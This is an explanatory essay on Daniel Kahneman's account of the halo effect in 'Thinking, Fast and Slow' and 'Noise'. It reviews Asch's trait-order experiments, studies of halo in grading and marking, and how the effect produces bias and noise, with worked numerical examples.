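# Daniel Kahneman on the halo effect in Thinking, Fast and Slow and Noise

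## How a first impression shapes the rest: System 1, Alan and Ben

The halo effect is the tendency for an overall or first impression of a person or thing to shape judgments of its other qualities. For example, voters who like a president's politics tend to like the president's voice too, though the two are unrelated. Dislike has the same effect.

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, named the effect in 1920 in a paper on how superiors rated their subordinates. A few writers had remarked on it earlier; Saal (1980) mentions work from 1909 and 1915. Thorndike noticed that ratings of supposedly separate qualities rose and fell together. In one judge's ratings of 137 aviation cadets, according to the early textbook *Procedures in employment psychology*, intelligence correlated .58 with leadership, .64 with character and .51 with physique, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.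 Intelligent cadets may well lead better, but it is harder to believe that they also have such superior physiques. Thorndike suspected that raters formed a general opinion of each man and let it influence every rating.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2002, discusses the halo effect in two books. *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) is a general account of how people judge and choose, and it treats the halo effect as a by-product of quick thinking. *Noise* (2021), which he wrote with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, is about unwanted variation among judgments that should be identical, and in it the halo effect partly explains why people disagree about the same case. The earlier book explains the mechanism by distinguishing fast, automatic thinking, which Kahneman calls System 1, from slow, effortful thinking, which he calls System 2. The two systems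 are kinds of mental work, not separate parts of the brain.

### Joan, Alan and Ben

Kahneman (2011) classifies the halo effect as "exaggerated emotional coherence" in chapter 7, *A Machine for Jumping to Conclusions*. His examples involve two processes that are worth distinguishing.

In one of Kahneman's examples, the halo effect fills a gap in what someone knows. A person meets a woman called Joan at a party and finds her easy to talk to. Later her name comes up as a possible donor to a charity. The person knows almost nothing about Joan's generosity, since there is little reason to think that agreeable guests are also generous givers. But thinking of Joan brings back the feeling of liking her, and because generosity is likeable too, she now seems generous. The person then likes her even more for being generous, without having learned anything new about her.

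The other process changes how we interpret the evidence we do get. Kahneman illustrates it with an example from the social psychologist Solomon Asch. Alan is intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Ben has the same six traits, listed in reverse order. Most readers much prefer Alan. Kahneman argues that the early words change the meaning of the later ones. An intelligent man's stubbornness probably has reasons behind it and may even earn respect, while intelligence makes an envious, stubborn man more dangerous. On this view, "stubborn" is like "bank", whose meaning depends on whether the previous sentence was about a river or money.

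The two cases call for different corrections. Joan's acquaintance needs to notice the lack of evidence and find some. Ben's critic already has all the evidence there is, and more won't help much if it is also interpreted in light of "envious". Kahneman adds that chance often determines the order in which people learn things about one another, and that the first impression is sometimes so strong that later information is "mostly wasted". He had noticed the same effect when marking exams, where the first essay he read in a booklet influenced how he judged the others.

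None of this feels like guessing to the person doing it, and the chapter explains why. Readers see the same ambiguous shape as a B between A and C and as a 13 between 12 and 14, without noticing that they have made a choice. Doubt requires holding two incompatible readings in mind at once, which takes effort and so belongs to System 2. Fast thinking keeps no record of the rejected reading. Kahneman sums up the general point as "what you see is all there is." System 1 makes the best story it can out of whatever ideas are active, and a fact that does not come to mind has no effect on the story. Confidence then depends on how coherent the story is, and surprisingly little on how much evidence supports it.

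He supports this with a study by his collaborator Amos Tversky and two graduate students. Participants read about a union representative whom the police had arrested in a drugstore. Some then heard a lawyer for only one side, while others heard lawyers for both. The lawyers added nothing that a reader could not have worked out from the background story, and the participants who heard one side knew that it was only one side. They still strongly favoured that side, and they were more confident than those who had heard both. The study did not test the halo effect, but a reader of Ben's list is in much the same position, except that nobody has mentioned that the same traits could be presented differently.

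### What Asch's students did

Kahneman's retelling is broadly accurate but simpler than the original. Asch (1946) reported ten experiments in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, mostly on beginning psychology students, and Alan and Ben come from the sixth. The lists had no names attached. An experimenter read the six words aloud, about five seconds apart, and then read them again. One group of 34 heard "intelligent" first and a separate group of 24 heard "envious" first, so no student could compare the two orders, as a reader of Kahneman's page can. The students wrote a short sketch of the person and then chose from pairs of opposite traits. Most of those who heard "intelligent" first described an able person with some faults, while most of those who heard "envious" first described a "problem", someone whose difficulties got in the way of his abilities. Asch noted that not everyone followed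 this pattern.

He also tried something closer to what Kahneman's reader does. Another 24 students heard the envious-first list, wrote their sketch, then heard the words in the other order and wrote again. A narrow majority of fourteen said their impression had changed, and ten said it had not. Some of the ten explained that they had waited for the end of the list before making up their minds, which suggests that at least a few people hold off judgment without being told to.

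The first words did not always determine the impression. In a seventh experiment, Asch put "evasive" at the beginning or end of a list of mostly flattering traits. The results were less clear than before but tended in the same direction. Some students who heard "evasive" last gave it little weight or left it out. Others revised their whole impression, and one wrote that the word "changed my entire idea of the person".

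Kahneman's account differs from the experiment in one place. He describes participants who first pictured a person with Alan's first three traits and then a supposedly different person with the last three. When asked whether one individual could have all six, he writes, most thought it was impossible. He names no source, but the set-up matches Asch's eighth experiment, where the result was milder. Asch told 52 students that the two people were really one and had them form an impression of that person. Thirty-two said they found this difficult, compared with nine of 24 who had heard the six words as a single list. Of the 52, 33 said they had formed a new impression, 12 that they had combined the old ones, and seven that they had done both. One student could imagine all the traits in one person but could not imagine the two earlier impressions belonging to the same person.

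Asch's paper also has a counterpart to Joan, though Kahneman does not mention it. Asch read a list of traits that included "warm" to 90 students, and the same list with "cold" in its place to 76 others. In the "warm" group, 91 per cent thought the person generous, while the "cold" group mostly thought the opposite. So people do infer generosity from pleasantness. But "warm" hardly changed the choices for honesty, reliability or strength, so Asch's results would have supported Kahneman's story less if he had asked about Joan's honesty. When Asch gave students only the word "warm" or "cold", their choices shifted for every quality on the checklist. That fits "what you see is all there is" rather well, since the impression spread furthest when students had the least other information.

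### Do the later words change their meaning, or just count for less?

Kahneman calls the six-word lists a classic and uses them to illustrate the halo effect. This is slightly odd, because Asch offered his experiments as an alternative to the halo effect as psychologists then understood it.

Asch set out the possible views as formulas. In the simplest, an impression is a sum, a + b + c + d + e, with each trait contributing a fixed amount. A modified version adds a favourable or unfavourable general impression that raises or lowers the evaluation of every trait. This was Thorndike's doctrine as Asch read it, and it treats the general impression as a source of error. Asch himself thought that people see traits as parts of an organised whole, and that a trait's content depends on its place in that whole. An intelligent man's gaiety differs in kind from a stupid man's, rather than being the same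 quality rated higher because we like him. Asch said explicitly that his students had not formed an undifferentiated "general impression", and part of his evidence was that "warm" did not change some traits.

His most direct evidence came from asking 31 students to compare the meanings of "critical" and "stubborn" when each appeared alongside "intelligent" and when it appeared alongside "impulsive". All 31 thought that "critical" meant something different in the two settings, and 19 thought the same of "stubborn", the word Kahneman chose. One of those who disagreed wrote that stubbornness was "the same in any language".

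Asch drew a practical lesson from this that is hard to reconcile with Kahneman's. He warned against making people judge "artificially isolated traits", as nearly all rating studies did, and thought that judges who saw each trait in relation to the person's other traits might judge better and agree more. He accepted that some problems require isolated judgments, and that people sometimes oversimplify and form too favorable an impression. But he couldn't check accuracy, because his lists of traits didn't describe real people.

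Norman Anderson, a psychologist who studied how people combine information, thought the order effect had a simpler explanation. In his account, each word has a fixed value, and the listener takes a weighted average in which later words get less weight, perhaps because attention flags. In an invented example, "intelligent" is worth +3, "industrious" +2, "impulsive" and "critical" 0, "stubborn" −1 and "envious" −3, and the weights fall from 6 for the first word to 1 for the last. Alan's average is then 23/21, or about +1.1, and Ben's is −16/21, or about −0.8. Alan comes out likeable and Ben does not, even though each word means the same thing in both descriptions.

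The comparison of "critical" and "stubborn" probably can't settle whether meanings change. A defender of fixed meanings can say that the students' general liking for the intelligent man influenced what they said about his stubbornness, which is the modified view that Asch rejected. But Birnbaum (1974) had people judge differences in likeableness between pairs of imaginary persons, each described by two adjectives, and the order in which they ranked those differences was inconsistent with any additive model. Even that doesn't show that meanings change, because the weight of one word might depend on the word it is paired with. The textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives both explanations: people attend more to what comes first, and what comes first affects how they interpret what follows.

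Kahneman writes as though the question were settled, saying that the first traits "change the very meaning" of the later ones. The question matters more than he suggests, because the answer determines how a judge can avoid the effect. Paying full attention to every item is enough if flagging attention is the only cause, but if the early items change the meaning of the later ones, attention won't help and the judge has to keep the items apart.

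### Whether the order effect holds up

Asch ran no statistical tests. Nauts and colleagues (2014), in *Forming Impressions of Personality*, point out that he also never analysed the written sketches systematically, though he relied heavily on them. Others soon repeated the work. Kelley (1950), in *Warm-Cold Variable in First Impressions*, mentions one team whose data agreed closely with Asch's on a number of the experiments. He also mentions a critic, Luchins, who found the whole method artificial.

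An online atlas of replications, FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, lists three for Asch's paper, two with mixed results and one failure. The failed replication, by Nauts and colleagues, did not concern the order of the traits. They repeated the warm-cold experiments with 1,023 people online to test whether warmth counts for more than competence, a claim that textbooks had come to credit to Asch. They found that it did not. Among those who saw the "warm" list, 55 per cent ranked "intelligent" as the most important trait, and under 20 per cent ranked "warm" as the most important. Psychologists call the claim about warmth the "primacy of warmth", which is different from the primacy effect, the greater influence of information that comes first.

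The best evidence on the primacy effect comes from Sullivan (2019), in *The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation*, who also tested an objection to the view that Asch's students made an error. A listener may reasonably assume that a speaker says the most important thing first. If so, the order of the list was itself information, and the students were right to use it. Sullivan told some participants that a human had compiled the list and others that a computer had put it in random order. Across five experiments with 2,882 people, there was a small primacy effect and no sign that assumptions about the speaker produced it. The contrast between Alan and Ben can make the effect seem larger than this. *Matters Order* (2019) reports a strong primacy effect in three preregistered experiments with nearly 900 people, but on implicit evaluations, the quick reactions that psychologists infer from indirect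 tasks instead of asking for an opinion.

The effect of order also depends on whether people give a judgment after every item or only once at the end. Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed in 1992 that people start from their current opinion and adjust it, and that the same bad news lowers a high opinion more than a low one. Suppose someone starts at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives a rating after every item. A good item closes half the distance to 1, and a bad item closes half the distance to 0. A good item followed by a bad one moves the rating to 0.75 and then 0.375, while the reverse order moves it to 0.25 and then 0.625, so the last item has more influence. For a short list of simple items with a single judgment at the end, as in Asch's task, they expected the first items to have more influence.

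Experiments on auditors fit this fairly well. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, in *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*, found that order made no difference when all the evidence pointed the same way. When the evidence was mixed, order mattered in one experiment only for auditors who revised their opinion step by step. In another, it mattered both for those auditors and for those who answered once at the end. So rating each item as it arrives can remove the first item's advantage, but it may give the last item an advantage instead.

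The most awkward result for Kahneman comes from a study that used filmed behaviour instead of adjectives. In *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020), 1,395 people judged the behaviour of 200 others in ten situations. The researchers expected early judgments to weigh most in the overall impression, but they didn't, and judgments from the later situations were more closely tied to it. Ten samples of someone's behaviour are much more informative than six words, and it would be strange if people ignored them. The researchers note that an early impression may also change how people treat someone, and so what they later get to see, which film cannot capture. Even so, "mostly wasted" seems to describe what happens to later information in the extreme case.

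### The instructor with the accent

The case for the halo effect does not depend on the order of traits in a list. Thorndike claimed that a general opinion of someone alters the judgment of particular qualities, but his correlations could not establish that, because pleasant people might really be better looking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, raised the same objection to the correlational work as a whole. They also thought the existing experiments had shown only a weak form of the effect, in which people guess at qualities they know little about, as with Joan, or interpret an ambiguous word, as with "stubborn". In the strong form, liking someone would change the judgment of something in plain view.

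To test it, they filmed two interviews, about seven minutes each, with the same Belgian psychology teacher, who spoke English with a marked French accent. He was friendly and respectful towards students in one, and in the other he was cold and rigid and said he set weekly quizzes because otherwise "you can't trust them to do the reading". Each of 118 University of Michigan students watched a filler interview with another teacher and then one of these two. They rated, on an eight-point scale, how much they thought they would like him, and said how appealing or irritating they found his looks, mannerisms and accent.

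Average liking was 5.48 among those who saw the warm version and 3.18 among those who saw the cold one. Most of the warm group found his appearance appealing, while most of the cold group found it irritating, although it was the same face. Ratings of his mannerisms split the same way. About half of the warm group liked his accent, while an overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating. The differences in ratings of appearance, mannerisms and accent were all far too large to be due to chance.

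He might have smiled more when he was playing the nice teacher. Nisbett and Wilson showed the films without sound to another 34 students, whose ratings of his looks and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions. This is a good check, though a small one. It couldn't rule out that he spoke more harshly when he was being cold, so the results for appearance are the most reliable.

Nisbett and Wilson also asked the students what had influenced them. They asked 34 students whether how much they liked the teacher had affected their other ratings, and most said it had not. They asked another 56 whether those other qualities had affected how much they liked him, and those who had seen the cold teacher said that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. This gets the experiment backwards, because the experimenters had varied his manner towards students. Nisbett and Wilson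 concede that the students may have been partly right, since perhaps he was unattractive to begin with and the warm group failed to notice. When questioned further, most students still denied that liking had affected their ratings, some of them heatedly. One woman insisted that she had judged his appearance before he began to talk "and then I stuck with it". A man had ticked the box saying that liking did affect his ratings, but it turned out that he didn't believe this. He said he had disliked the accent a little, and that had made him dislike the teacher more.

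## Grading one question at a time, and why independent errors cancel

Most of the students in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment denied that liking the teacher had affected their other ratings, so simply resolving to be fair probably won't help a grader much. When Kahneman suspected a halo effect in his own marking, he changed the order in which he worked.

Early in his career as a professor, Kahneman graded exams the usual way, scoring all of one student's essays before moving on to the next student. Eventually he noticed that each student's scores were suspiciously similar. If the first essay was good, he gave a vague sentence in the second the benefit of the doubt, assuming that someone who had done so well would not make a foolish mistake. He had told the class that the two essays counted equally, but a student with one strong essay and one weak one would get a different total depending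 on which he read first.

Suppose a student's two essays deserve 90 and 60, and the grader pulls the second mark he gives 30 per cent of the way towards the first. If he reads the strong essay first, he gives it 90 and the weak one 60 + 0.3 × 30 = 69, which averages 79.5. If he reads the weak essay first, he gives it 60 and the strong one 90 − 0.3 × 30 = 81, which averages 70.5. The student deserves 75 either way. If the first essay he reads deserves x₁ and the second x₂, the average is 0.65x₁ + 0.35x₂, so the first essay carries 65 per cent of the weight instead of 50.

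Under his new procedure, Kahneman scored every student's answer to the first question before reading any answers to the second. He wrote the scores on the inside back page of each booklet so that he would not see the first score while reading the second essay. But he saw it when he turned to the back to enter the second score, and sometimes he was about to give a poor mark to a student whose first essay had earned top marks. He was tempted to narrow the gap by changing the mark he had not yet written down, and he found it hard to keep to his rule of never doing so. A separate score sheet for each question would have removed the temptation.

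Kahneman was now less confident in his grades, which he took as a good sign. He thought their earlier consistency had been spurious, and that the new inconsistency was real, partly because no single question measures well what a student knows and partly because his own grading was unreliable. This is plausible, but a loss of confidence does not prove a gain in accuracy. Random grading would also put top marks next to poor ones, and would also justify low confidence. Kahneman reports no data, such as a set of booklets marked both ways.

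Some evidence suggests that confidence and the halo effect go together. Sanrey, Bressoux and colleagues (2020), in *A new method for studying the halo effect in teachers' judgement*, asked teachers to predict which items on standardised French tests each of their pupils would get right. The predictions were more uniform than the pupils' real results, and in a second study, with 20 teachers and 180 pupils, the halo effect was stronger when the teachers felt more certain. So graders who feel very sure have some reason to doubt their judgement, but something that makes them less sure won't necessarily make them grade better.

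### Pennies, witnesses and meetings

Kahneman presents his procedure as a case of decorrelating errors, which means arranging judgments so that a mistake in one does not carry over into the others. His main illustration is a task from James Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds*, guessing how many pennies are in a jar. Most people guess badly, some far too high and others far too low, but the average of many guesses tends to be quite accurate because the errors largely cancel. If the guessers hear one another's answers, their errors become more alike and cancel less.

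The police keep witnesses apart for the same reason. Dishonest witnesses might agree on a story, and even honest witnesses who talk to each other tend to make the same mistakes, so the second testimony adds less to the first. Kahneman suggests that everyone in a meeting write a very brief summary of their position before the discussion starts. Otherwise the people who speak early and assertively have too much influence, and the others side with them.

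How much does the correlation matter? Suppose that each of n judgments has an error with standard deviation σ, and that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is made up of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

With four judgments and σ = 10, the standard error of the average is 5 if the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the standard error is about 7.9, and the four judgments are equivalent to only 4/2.5 = 1.6 independent ones. Adding more judges helps little, because at that correlation the standard error always stays above about 7.1. Even a thousand judgments are equivalent to slightly fewer than two independent ones.

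The formula applies only to errors that scatter around the right answer. If thick glass makes the jar look fuller to everyone, the average will be too high however many people guess. AI graders can have the same problem. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models mark 977 Brazilian practice essays at least three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The harshest model's marks averaged 189 points below the human ones. Averaging a model's repeated marks made its score more stable but no more accurate.

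Kahneman's grading problem differs slightly from the pennies problem because one person was judging several different essays. In the two-essay example, suppose the grader also makes an independent random error on each essay, with a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the average is then 7.1 with equal weights and only slightly higher, 7.4, with weights of 65 and 35. The unequal weights do most of their harm by moving this student's average 4.5 points up or down, depending on which essay the grader reads first.

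### Able students often write well twice

Similar marks within a booklet don't prove a halo effect, because students who know the subject tend to do well on both questions. Psychologists call a real correlation between the qualities being rated "true halo", and what the rater adds to it "halo error". William Cooper's 1981 review, *Ubiquitous Halo*, counted true halo as one source of the correlations in ratings, alongside several that come from the rater. So Kahneman's uniform marks may have been partly right.

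True and illusory halo are so hard to tell apart that *Nature and Consequences of Halo Error* (1993) recommends that applied researchers stop using measures of halo as outcomes for now. It also disputes the assumption that halo is always harmful. In *Does True Halo Affect Observed Halo?*, people rated videotapes in which the real correlation between qualities varied widely, and only extreme differences in that correlation reliably changed the correlation between the ratings. Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, found that true halo and halo error were unrelated. Even statistics designed to remove the effect of real ability can vary with the analysis. For the same human essay raters, Sunkavalli got halo values from .00 to .26 in one analysis and from .36 to .59 in another.

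One way round the problem is to ask a question with a known answer. *Quantifying halo effects in students evaluation of teaching* (2021) compared students' answers about the capacity of their lecture room with the room's actual size. It found a halo effect even in these answers, although they remained informative.

True halo suggests that Kahneman's old method is a reasonable way to guess what a student knows. If good students usually write two good essays, a good first essay is evidence about how to read a vague sentence in the second. But the total already includes the first essay's mark. If the first essay also raises the second mark, it counts twice, while the second essay has no effect on the first mark.

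The total is distorted because the first essay influences the mark for the second, but not the other way round. Suppose the grader marks both essays and then moves each mark 30 per cent of the way towards the other. The marks of 90 and 60 become 81 and 69, and the average is still 75 whichever he read first. A grader who wants to use one essay to interpret the other can therefore do so after marking both, as long as he adjusts both marks in this way.

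Sometimes an earlier answer should affect the mark for a later one. A student might make a mistake in one calculation and then use the wrong result correctly in the next, and many mark schemes give credit for the correct reasoning. In *Why Item Mark?*, Pinot de Moira (2011) recommends that examiners see such linked questions together and unrelated questions separately.

### Does it improve marking?

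The cleanest test for a halo effect in marking keeps the work the same and changes what the grader has seen before. In *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students* (2014), Malouff, Stein and colleagues randomly assigned 159 university teachers and teaching assistants to grade a good oral presentation by a student, a poor one by the same student, or none. All of them then marked the same piece of written work. Those who had seen the good presentation gave it higher marks than those who had seen the poor one, and those who had seen neither gave marks in between. True halo cannot explain the difference, because the written work did not vary.

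Malouff and Thorsteinsson (2016), in *Bias in grading*, combined 20 experiments with 1,935 graders and found that irrelevant information about students biased grades by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, which is fairly large for an exam. That information included race and physical attractiveness as well as earlier work, so the average is not an estimate of the halo effect from one essay to the next.

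The evidence that marking one question at a time produces better grades is less impressive. In *Comparing Vertical and Horizontal Scoring of Open-Ended Questionnaires*, Allalouf, Klapfer and Fronton (2008) had four trained raters score 18-question questionnaires from 180 applicants to medical school. Two raters scored each questionnaire whole, and the other two scored one question at a time. Agreement between raters averaged .77 for question-by-question scoring and .73 for whole-questionnaire scoring, a difference that could easily be chance. The two sets of scores had a median correlation of .90. Question-by-question scores correlated better with a separate test of judgment and decision-making, at .28 against .16, but their advantage on the other three comparisons was too small to be reliable.

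Allalouf and colleagues also took the nearly equal average scores, 39.9 and 39.3, as a sign that there had been no halo effect, but a halo raises some candidates' marks and lowers others', so it can leave the average unchanged. Their suggestion that precise scoring instructions left little room for a halo is more convincing. If they are right, Kahneman's method is most useful for loosely specified essays like the ones he graded.

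Exam boards in England have tried something similar on a larger scale, scanning scripts and sending different questions to different examiners. *Quality of Marking* (2014), a review by the exams regulator Ofqual, describes an experiment by Black and Curcin in which 12 examiners marked 50 scripts both as whole scripts and question by question. There was a halo effect only when they marked whole scripts. Marking by question also seemed to eliminate the most extreme errors in students' grades, but it made students no more likely to get the correct grade.

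In the same experiment, the marks for different questions agreed slightly better under whole-script marking (.795 against .752 on Cronbach's alpha, a standard index). Ofqual reads this as a hint that whole-script marking may be more consistent. The halo effect could equally explain it, since an examiner who lets one answer influence the next will produce marks that agree, and Kahneman distrusted that kind of consistency.

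The most favourable result comes from two geography papers that an exam board switched to question-level marking and then back again. AQA's *Gains in marking reliability from item level marking* reports substantial gains in reliability, but for the highest-performing candidates. Even these gains may not come from removing a halo effect, because the switch also spread each script across several examiners, whereas Kahneman marked everything himself.

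### What the procedure leaves in place

Marking by question stops one essay from affecting how a grader marks the same student's next one, but it doesn't remove an impression the grader brings to every essay. A grader who recognises a name may give that student the benefit of the doubt on every question, and the errors will still be correlated. Hiding names removes most of this problem, although Pinot de Moira notes that graders can still see the handwriting. A detailed marking sheet may not be enough. In *Leniency and halo effects in marking undergraduate short research projects*, McKinstry, Cameron and colleagues (2004) found a difference of about half a grade involving the marks of supervisors who had worked with the students, even though the markers used such a sheet.

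Pinot de Moira argues for several examiners per script because an examiner who is harsh on one question will tend to be harsh on the next, so the errors add up. If ten examiners shared the script, the errors would mostly cancel. The argument is sound if examiners are harsh on every question, but Black and Curcin found that theirs tended to be harsh or lenient only on particular questions.

A halo can also form within a single answer when a grader gives it several marks. In *Halo effects in grading student projects* (2007), Dennis found substantial halo among expert graders who marked as they read, and it was stronger between marks for the same section than for different sections. Lohmann, Lötscher and colleagues (2025), in *Testing teacher judgments comprehensively*, analysed 6,300 judgments by 315 trainee teachers and found that the quality of an essay's language and content affected how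 the trainees rated its other qualities. These effects were much smaller than the trainees' ability to tell better essays from worse ones. For AI graders, Sunkavalli roughly halved the halo, from a median of .31 to .16, by asking for each criterion in a separate request, so that no request included an earlier mark. A human grader can't forget an essay so completely, but could mark the whole pile for content before starting on style.

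Finally, someone's answer has to be graded last. Pei, Wang and Li found in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias* that work graded later in a session got lower marks and more complaints from students. Canvas, the grading software, sorts students by surname unless the grader changes the setting. According to UMSI's *Keeping up with the Joneses?* (2024), students near the end of the alphabet scored about 0.6 points out of 100 lower than those near the beginning, and the gap reversed for the few graders who worked from Z to A.

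This effect is small, but it could accumulate under Kahneman's procedure. He does not mention shuffling the booklets between questions. If he kept them in the same order, he was tired each time he graded the student at the bottom of the pile, and those errors would not cancel.

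## When the halo effect produces bias and when it produces noise

A grader who reads a student's strong essay before the weak one will mark that student too high. Another grader might make the same mistake or the opposite one, depending on which essay he reads first. *Noise* is largely about the difference between errors that judges share and errors that vary from judge to judge. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call the first kind bias (in the statistical sense) and the second noise, and they argue that a psychological bias such as the halo effect can produce both.

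### Two equations

Bias is the average error in a set of judgments. Noise is the unwanted variation among them, measured by their standard deviation. In an example from *Noise*, forecasters at an imaginary retail company predict its market share in one region. Their forecasts average 44 per cent, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the true share turns out to be 34 per cent, so the bias and the noise are both 10 points. A year earlier, before anyone knew the true share, the company could have measured the noise but not the bias.

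To combine the two, the authors square every error and take the average, which statisticians call the mean squared error. Each forecaster's error is the bias b plus a remainder e, and its square is b² + 2be + e². The remainders average zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over all the forecasters:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

For the retail company this is 100 + 100 = 200. Halving either the bias or the noise reduces it to 125. Halving the noise shrinks the large errors, but it looks less helpful because it raises the share of forecasts that are too high from 84 to 98 per cent.

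The other equation needs several judges and several cases. In a study published in 1981, 208 American federal judges each set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical offenders. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and the standard deviation for a typical case was 3.4 years. Part of that was level noise, which arises because some judges are harsher than others on average, and it came to 2.4 years. The rest was pattern noise, which arises because judges differ in how they respond to particular cases:

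system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Pattern noise was therefore √(3.4² − 2.4²), which is also about 2.4 years. One judge's sentences were 2.0 years shorter than average, so we would expect him to give 1.7 years in a case where the average was 3.7, but he gave 4. Since nobody knows the right sentence, *Noise* treats the average for each case as correct, which assumes zero bias.

Pattern noise consists of a stable part, which would recur if the judge saw the case again, and occasion noise, which is the variation in one judge's response to the same case at different times or in different circumstances. The squares of these two parts also add up to the square of pattern noise.

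### Four shuffled cards

Chapter 13 of *Noise* introduces the halo effect with an example in which four shuffled cards describe a candidate for an executive job. The first two cards read "intelligent" and "persistent", and the reader forms a good opinion. The next two read "cunning" and "unprincipled", and the reader's opinion falls. According to the authors, it doesn't fall far enough, since the same cards in reverse order would make the candidate seem much less appealing. People form a consistent impression quickly and change it too little when new facts arrive, which the authors call excessive coherence or the halo effect.

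The example closely resembles Asch's lists of traits, and the chapter gives no figures for it. The shuffling is an improvement, though, because it rules out the objection Sullivan tested, that a speaker's choice of order conveys information. The authors also write that suspending judgment "was not an option". That is too strong, since some of Asch's students did wait for the end of the list.

Kahneman's use of the term "halo effect" shifted after 2011. The introduction to *Thinking, Fast and Slow* uses the effect to illustrate how biases recur predictably. When a handsome, confident speaker walks on stage, we can expect the audience to overrate what he says. The book's fuller account stresses liking and the ambiguity of words. *Noise* still relies on ambiguity. "Cunning," for example, is a mild fault in someone we think intelligent and an awful one in someone we think unprincipled. But *Noise*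 adds confirmation bias, which makes readers give conflicting evidence too little weight. It therefore uses both of the explanations that divided Asch and Anderson, changed meaning and reduced weight, without saying how much each contributes.

*Noise* treats much of the emotional part of the halo effect as "conclusion bias", the tendency to start from the answer one wants. It illustrates this with an example about politicians' looks and voices, much like the earlier book's example of the president's voice. The card example depends mainly on order, which can vary by chance, so the resulting error is much harder to predict. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly that when he was helping companies deal with bias, he was often struck that its effect was less predictable than people normally assume.

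### The attractive candidate and the claims adjusters

*Noise* gives two examples. Most recruiters will form a favourable first impression of a good-looking job candidate. If looks are irrelevant to the job, these recruiters will all overrate the candidate, and this shared error is bias. Insurance claims adjusters, by contrast, learn the facts of a claim in whatever order they arrive, so their first impressions differ haphazardly. Excessive coherence carries these differences into their final judgments, producing noise.

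The marks from the two-essay example show how this works. Suppose that two job candidates each have a strength worth 90 and a weakness worth 60, so that both deserve 75. An interviewer who meets the strength first gives 79.5, and one who meets the weakness first gives 70.5. With two interviewers, four simple arrangements are possible:

| What the interviewers meet first | Interviewer 1's scores for A and B | Interviewer 2's scores for A and B | Error |
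|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of each candidate | 79.5, 70.5 | 70.5, 79.5 | Pattern noise of 4.5 |
| Always the strength | 79.5, 79.5 | 79.5, 79.5 | Bias of 4.5 |
| Interviewer 1 always the strength, interviewer 2 always the weakness | 79.5, 79.5 | 70.5, 70.5 | Level noise of 4.5 |
| Both A's strength and B's weakness | 79.5, 70.5 | 79.5, 70.5 | Bias of +4.5 for A and −4.5 for B |

Every score is wrong by 4.5, so the mean squared error is 20.25 in all four rows. But averaging the two interviewers' scores gives both candidates the correct 75 when one interviewer sees the strength first and the other sees the weakness first. When both see the strength first, the average is still wrong by 4.5.

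The errors cancel this neatly only because the two orders are exact opposites. If a coin toss decides each interviewer's order, the two will have the same order half the time, and averaging won't help in those cases. Over many candidates, averaging two such interviewers still halves the mean squared error, to about 10.1.

Errors with the same squared size can also differ in how much harm they do. If a firm only wants to know which candidate is better, scoring both at 79.5 is harmless because they still tie. The last row is worse because A beats B for no good reason, and comparing the interviewers' scores won't reveal the error because they agree perfectly. The good-looking candidate's case is probably closer to this row than to the one where everybody gets 79.5, since the other applicants won't all be good-looking. The average error across both candidates in the last row is zero, which might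 suggest that there is no bias. *Noise* avoids this mistake by squaring each case's bias before averaging over cases.

Whether an error is bias or noise also depends on whose judgments we put together. An interviewer who always hears about strengths first is biased if we look only at her scores. If we also include a colleague who always hears about weaknesses first, her same scores contribute to level noise. *Noise* treats two asylum judges in the same courthouse this way. One admitted 5 per cent of applicants and the other 88 per cent, and the book describes them as biased in different directions and counts the difference between them as system noise. A single judgment can be wrong, but we can't divide its error into bias and noise without knowing what other judges would have said.

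### Which kind of noise?

Chapter 13 says only that the adjusters' differing first impressions produce "system noise", but later chapters allow a more exact answer. If the order of the information is a matter of chance, the same adjuster might have reached a different figure on another day, so the error is occasion noise, which is part of pattern noise. In a similar example in Chapter 16, someone who has just read about a student whose drug use wrecked his plans for law school will pay more attention to another student's pot-smoking, but would probably have forgotten the article a couple of weeks later.

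The halo effect can also contribute to stable pattern noise if the same detail makes the same impression on a judge every time. *Noise* describes a reader whom the student reminds of a relative who repeatedly came close to success and then failed. That reader would have made the same association last week. A fixed habit, such as always asking about strengths first, can produce level noise, as in the table.

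Even good looks may cause more noise than the example of the attractive candidate suggests. *Noise* describes experiments by Alexander Todorov's group at Princeton, in which people recruited online rated computer-generated faces twice, a week apart. Differences between the faces explained only 18 per cent of the variance in ratings of trustworthiness, and the other 82 per cent was noise. Stable pattern noise was the largest part, followed by level noise and occasion noise. The raters were not recruiters, and Kahneman and his co-authors expect professionals to agree more. Still, if recruiters react to faces at all like this, a strikingly attractive candidate may impress nearly everyone, but an ordinary-looking one will impress some recruiters and put off others, and each recruiter will probably react the same way a week later.

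The book gives other estimates of how large the components are. Pattern noise made up 80 per cent of system noise among an insurance company's underwriters, and 61 to 63 per cent in an experiment on punitive damages. The book's strongest evidence comes from a study of bail decisions. Researchers built a statistical model of each of 173 judges and applied all the models to 141,833 cases. Stable pattern noise accounted for 26 per cent of the variance and level noise for 7 per cent. The models could not show occasion noise, because a model gives the same answer for the same case every time.

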